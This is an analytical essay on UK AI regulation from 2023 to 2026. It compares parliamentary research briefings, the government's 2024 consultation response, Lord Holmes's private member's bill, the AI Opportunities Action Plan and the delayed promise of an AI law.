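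Job applicants in Paris and London are currently in much the same position. The EU's high-risk rules do not yet apply to recruitment, so both depend on equality and data protection law. The EU has gone further on testing for ethnic bias, for which an employer may need to know applicants' ethnicity, which is sensitive data. It now allows employers, as well as developers, to use such data for this purpose where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. In its white paper, the UK government recognised the same difficulty and left it to regulators' judgement.

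### The view from the European Parliament's researchers

The European Parliament's research service briefs members much as the Library does. Its two-page note *The United Kingdom and artificial intelligence* (Szczepański, 2024) calls the British approach "light-touch" and "hold and wait". It gives the government's argument that this helps innovation, but says that the lack of horizontal laws may create a complicated patchwork. In the white paper, ministers had used "patchwork" to describe the problem that their framework was meant to solve.

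The Library explains each system largely in the words of the institution that designed it. Szczepański draws more on outside sources, including law firms and the Institute for Government, a British think tank that saw joint work between the US and EU as a risk to the UK's influence. Szczepański's note also contains small errors, such as listing the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology among the regulators.

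Szczepański's note is more useful than the Library's article on one subject, how far EU law reaches into the UK. Szczepański explains that the Act will affect British companies that operate in the EU or whose systems' output has an effect there. The note also quotes a House of Commons committee's warning that parts of the Act might apply directly in Northern Ireland under the Windsor Framework, which governs its trade after Brexit. The Library presents the Act as a foreign alternative that the UK could study and decline. But the 2021 draft already covered suppliers outside the EU, and respondents to the UK's 2022 consultation had warned that businesses would end up following the strictest rules anyway.

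None of the Library's known later pieces on AI is about the EU Act, and no update to the comparison can be confirmed. An update would have fitted naturally in the briefing on Lord Holmes's bill, published on 18 March 2024, five days after the European Parliament's vote. The July 2023 article still states that negotiators should agree the final text by late 2023 or early 2024.

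## From the February 2024 consultation response to the January 2025 action plan

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its response to the white paper consultation on 6 February 2024, over four months late. The response mostly confirmed what the department had already proposed. It kept the five principles unchanged and left existing regulators to apply them. For the large majority of AI systems, the department still preferred to regulate particular uses rather than the technology itself. However, its position on the most powerful general-purpose models had changed. In March 2023 it had considered specific action on large language models premature, but it now described what binding rules for their developers might contain.

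### Requests and money for regulators

The department asked 13 regulators, including Ofcom, the ICO, the Bank of England and the schools inspectorate Ofsted, to publish their approach to AI by 30 April 2024. It made the same request to the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department. It asked each body to describe the AI risks in its field, what it was doing about them, its plans for the next 12 months, and how its current skills compared with what it needed. The question about skills was probably the most useful, because the white paper's research had found possible gaps in expertise at many regulators.

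Ministers also announced over £100m, which PoliticsHome reported was existing funding. Of this, £80m was for nine research hubs, £9m was for a research partnership with the United States, and only £10m was for regulators' skills and tools. Shared equally, that £10m comes to about £700,000 for each of the 14 bodies. The government was spending more freely on its own staff. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and over 160 by the end of that year, including staff at the new AI Safety Institute.

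The department postponed the duty to have due regard. Many respondents had seen benefits in it, though some accepted that starting without one allowed more flexibility. Ministers said they would decide after looking at the regulators' published plans, reviewing regulators' powers and settling their wider approach to AI legislation. The review of powers mattered most, because a plan could not give regulators the statutory basis that some had said they lacked.

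The department admitted that work on the promised copyright code of practice had failed. The Intellectual Property Office had brought rights holders and AI developers together to write the code, but they could not agree on it. Ministers would now lead the talks themselves and look for ways to show rights holders whether developers had used their work.

### The case for binding requirements

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology based its case on a weakness in context-based regulation, which is that no single regulator is responsible for a general-purpose model. The same model can run in both a hospital's software and a recruiter's, so one flaw can do harm in both places. Existing law applies mostly to the organisations that use AI, and they may be unable to find or fix a fault in a model that another company trained.

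The department illustrated this with a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd. The firm buys a shortlisting tool from a British supplier, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The training data reflected past bias in employment. The tool rejects Ms Smith, who is clearly suitable for the job, and she brings a discrimination claim. The accountancy firm will normally be liable under equality law, and the supplier in limited circumstances. The law is difficult to apply to the foreign developer, so the company best able to prevent the harm has the least legal reason to do so.

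New duties would fall on the few developers at the top of this chain. The department suggested selecting them by a combination of the computing power used to train a model and the model's results in tests of risky capabilities. The thresholds would change as the technology advanced. Developers above them might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks or meet corporate governance standards.

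Ministers relied on voluntary measures for the time being. Seven leading companies had published safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and leading developers had promised the AI Safety Institute priority access to their systems for testing. The institute was not a regulator and did not intend to certify any system as safe.

The department would consider a law only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, if it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, and if existing legal powers could not deal with the risks. It would also need to be confident that the law would significantly reduce those risks without unduly dampening innovation and competition. Each condition is reasonable, but together they set a high bar, and the clearest evidence that voluntary measures have failed may be the harm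 that a law was meant to prevent. The department warned that companies were competing intensely and that their incentives might not always be "aligned with the public good". It expected every country to need legislation eventually but gave no date.

### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes thought that ministers already knew enough to act. His private member's bill had its second reading on 22 March 2024, four days after the House of Lords Library published its briefing. The first six of the nine clauses in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* contain most of the policy. The table compares them with Viscount Camrose's reply for the government, as reported in Hansard, the official record of debates.

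| Clause | What it would do | The minister's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI Authority | Create a body to check that regulators take account of AI, look for gaps between them, review existing law and monitor risks | A non-statutory function inside the department was more proportionate for now |
| 2. Principles | Make the Authority have regard to the white paper's five principles and to others, including inclusive design and proportionality | The government expected to need a duty on regulators, after an initial period without one |
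| 3. Sandboxes | Make the Authority work with regulators on schemes in which firms test products on real customers, on a small scale | Four regulators were about to pilot an advisory service |
| 4. Responsible officers | Make every business that develops, deploys or uses AI appoint an officer for its safe and unbiased use | Too soon, even for the most capable systems |
| 5. Transparency and labelling | Make developers report all third-party data and intellectual property used in training and show that they had consent; make suppliers label AI products; open businesses to accredited auditors | Nobody had yet proved a labelling technology at scale; an update on copyright would follow soon |
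| 6. Public engagement | Make the Authority run a long-term programme of public consultation | None |

Clause 2 would require only the AI Authority to have regard to the white paper's principles, although Lord Holmes told the House that he had put them "on a statutory footing". Ofcom, the ICO and the other regulators that deal with companies would have no such duty. The duty in the white paper would have applied to those regulators, so on this point the bill was milder than the policy Lord Holmes was criticising. The Authority's first function is to "ensure" that regulators take account of AI, but the bill gives it no express power to instruct them. A minister could also abolish the Authority by regulations, after consulting and with the approval of both Houses.

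Clauses 4 and 5 would affect far more people. A corner shop that answers customers with a chatbot is a business that uses AI, and clause 4 has no exemption for small firms. Lord Holmes answered that the officer was a role, which need not be full-time in a start-up, and that the principle of proportionality would limit the burden. Clause 4 would also require companies to cover AI in their annual strategic reports, but the part of the Companies Act it amends applies only to quoted companies.

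Clause 5 would require "clear and unambiguous health warnings" for AI products. Lord Ranger, a Conservative who welcomed the debate, thought these warnings would make it harder to work with industry on building public trust. He also doubted that a single authority could do everything listed in clause 1 without vast resources.

Lord Young, another Conservative, had searched the white paper and the February response for a list of all the country's regulators and what they regulate, but found none. He gave schools as an example. The Department for Education, Ofsted, the exams regulator Ofqual and the Office for Students all have some responsibility for education, and he could not tell which was monitoring the use of AI to mark homework or tutor children at home. If the bill did not survive in full, he wanted Parliament to keep the provision for finding such gaps. Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd went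 further, calling the decision to leave the current regulatory system in place the "fundamental flaw" in the government's approach. He wanted simple principles and would consider self-regulation, provided the regulator was independent.

The Library correctly judged that the bill would depart from government policy, but most of the Authority's functions were already in the white paper's plans for central government. Lord Holmes said that in many ways the Authority would not be much bigger in scope than the department's own unit. The larger departures were the independent statutory body and the compulsory duties on businesses.

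Lord Clement-Jones saw the departure as a merit. Hansard shows that Baroness Twycross, speaking for Labour, repeated the Library's point second-hand and then disputed the government's claim that legislation would be premature. She said a Labour government "would act decisively and not delay". She supported the principles behind the bill but kept an open mind about the solution it proposed.

Viscount Camrose replied that rules made too soon could be ineffective, disproportionate or quickly out of date. Lord Holmes had already asked what ministers would know in 12 months that they did not know now. The minister's best answer was that by then regulators would have published their plans and the government would have reviewed their powers. That was a fair reason to wait a few months before deciding on the duty, but a much weaker reason to delay the search for gaps that Lord Young wanted. Lord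 Holmes closed by summing up the government's position with the Yorkshire saying "see all, hear all, do nowt".

The bill then passed through the Lords quickly. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2023) shows that members dispensed with the committee stage on 24 April, as they usually do when nobody has tabled amendments, and gave the bill its third reading on 10 May. Lord Leong, for Labour, found a consensus in the House on "the need for some kind of AI regulation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024). The prime minister called a general election later that month and the bill fell. Whittaker noted in *AI Regulations for the UK?* that Lord Holmes reintroduced the bill on 4 March 2025 with its text unchanged. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]* (2025) lists only the first reading for that session, a formality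 without debate.

### The AI Opportunities Action Plan

Matt Clifford's plan of January 2025 was mainly about growth. Most of his 50 recommendations concern computing power, data, skills and the use of AI in business and public services. He wanted the government to fund regulators to build their AI skills, to include safe innovation in its strategic guidance to them, and to work with them on sandboxes in priority sectors. He also wanted each regulator to publish annually how it had enabled innovation and growth driven by AI. A year earlier, ministers had asked regulators to analyse AI risks in their sectors.

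Clifford thought that more radical change might be necessary if these measures did not work. *United Kingdom*, a commentary by the law firm Ashurst, highlights the possibility that the government might override sector regulation that impeded progress. Clifford's example was a central body with a higher tolerance for risk, which could license trials of AI products that sector rules would otherwise prevent, and would accept liability for them. Lord Holmes also wanted a central body, but its main job would have been to find gaps in regulation. He nevertheless called the plan "excellent" in the Lords, and argued that the breadth of its recommendations across the economy showed the need for a cross-sector law.

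The most disputed recommendation was to make the UK's rules on text and data mining at least as competitive as the EU's. EU law lets companies mine works they can lawfully access, unless the rights holder has opted out. The equivalent UK exception covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024, a month before the plan appeared, ministers had begun consulting on an exception with an opt-out. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) records that Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, welcomed the plan on the committee's behalf except for this recommendation. Her committee had already opposed the broader exception proposed in 2022.

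The government said it would take forward all 50 recommendations. In June 2025 Lord Vallance, the science minister, told the Lords that he knew how difficult the work would be, and mentioned the state of public data and the shortage of skills across the civil service (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Leca's *Flexible or fragmented?* reports that, by its own count, the government had delivered 38 of the 50 by early 2026. At an evidence session on AI and human rights, the committee's chair told Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, that critics thought the plan put innovation ahead of effective regulation (UK Parliament transcript).

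The Library's fullest known account of the plan is a very short passage in an article for a debate on 8 January 2026, in which Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked how ministers would keep advanced AI safe and controllable. The article mentions one recommendation, to keep supporting and expanding the AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. It says the government agreed, intended to establish the institute as a statutory body, and would consult on legislation. This was the right recommendation to pick for a debate about control, but members who knew the plan only from this article would not have learned that it was mostly about growth, or what it recommended for regulators.

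The article's history of binding rules is more misleading. It starts with Labour's 2024 manifesto and leaves out the case for such rules that the Conservative government made in February 2024. It cites the guidance for regulators that the government published alongside its consultation response, but not the response itself. Readers could easily conclude that rules for the most powerful models were a Labour idea, although both parties had proposed to regulate a small number of developers.

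### The promised AI law

Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024 repeated the aim but did not name a bill. The promised regulation was much narrower than the law Lord Holmes wanted, which would have covered every sector. Ministers could therefore reject his proposal and still be committed to bringing Parliament the law promised in their manifesto.

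He kept asking, and the answers became less definite. On 29 April 2025 Lord Vallance said that the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation" and was refining its proposals (Parallel Parliament, 2025). On 21 July he said that officials were preparing a consultation, and Lord Holmes replied that he had hoped to have it for his summer reading (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). In November Baroness Lloyd of Effra promised only to update Parliament on the timing of "any consultations" ahead of "any legislation" (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*). She also reminded members that AI was already regulated (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, 2025).

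The government's plans changed at least twice during 2025. The House of Lords Library cites a June 2025 Guardian report that ministers had dropped a short AI bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session. On 3 December Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Peter Kyle as technology secretary, told a Commons committee that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one all-encompassing bill. The Library still described the principles for regulators as non-statutory, almost three years after the white paper had raised the prospect of a legal duty.

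RPC's *Part 1* (2026), a law firm's guide dated 1 June 2026, says that observers had expected the bill in late 2024 and that ministers had still not released a draft. It says they delayed "apparently" to stay closer to the United States, which was taking a more pro-innovation line. The parliamentary calendar also made delay easier. A House of Lords Library piece on years without a King's Speech explains that the government extended the session that began in July 2024 until April 2026. Ministers therefore had no new legislative programme to present in 2025.

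The next King's Speech, in May 2026, included a regulating for growth bill. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister told the Lords on 4 June that the bill would create "cross-economy sandboxing powers" for businesses. The white paper, Lord Holmes's bill and Clifford's plan had all included sandboxes, which are probably the easiest part of the three to agree on because they help companies try out products. Sandboxes do not place duties on the developers of the most powerful models.

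The minister was replying to a debate in which Lord Holmes again asked for a cross-sector bill and quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's description of the government's approach as "increasingly out of step with public attitudes" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The previous November, he had cited the institute's finding that 72% of people surveyed would feel more comfortable with AI if it were specifically regulated. This finding is good evidence that the public wants some kind of law, but it does not help Parliament choose between his bill and a narrower one.

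In the summary of its In Focus article for the June debate, the House of Lords Library states that the UK has no AI-specific legislation or regulators, and that the government planned an AI bill but "has since opted for a more targeted approach". It then gives each side's main argument: supporters of a cross-sector law think it necessary to deal with a broad range of current and future risks, and critics fear that it would burden businesses and hold back innovation. Calling the government's approach "more targeted" is generous to ministers, because the law in Labour's manifesto was already aimed at a handful of companies, and by June 2026 the government had not published even a draft.
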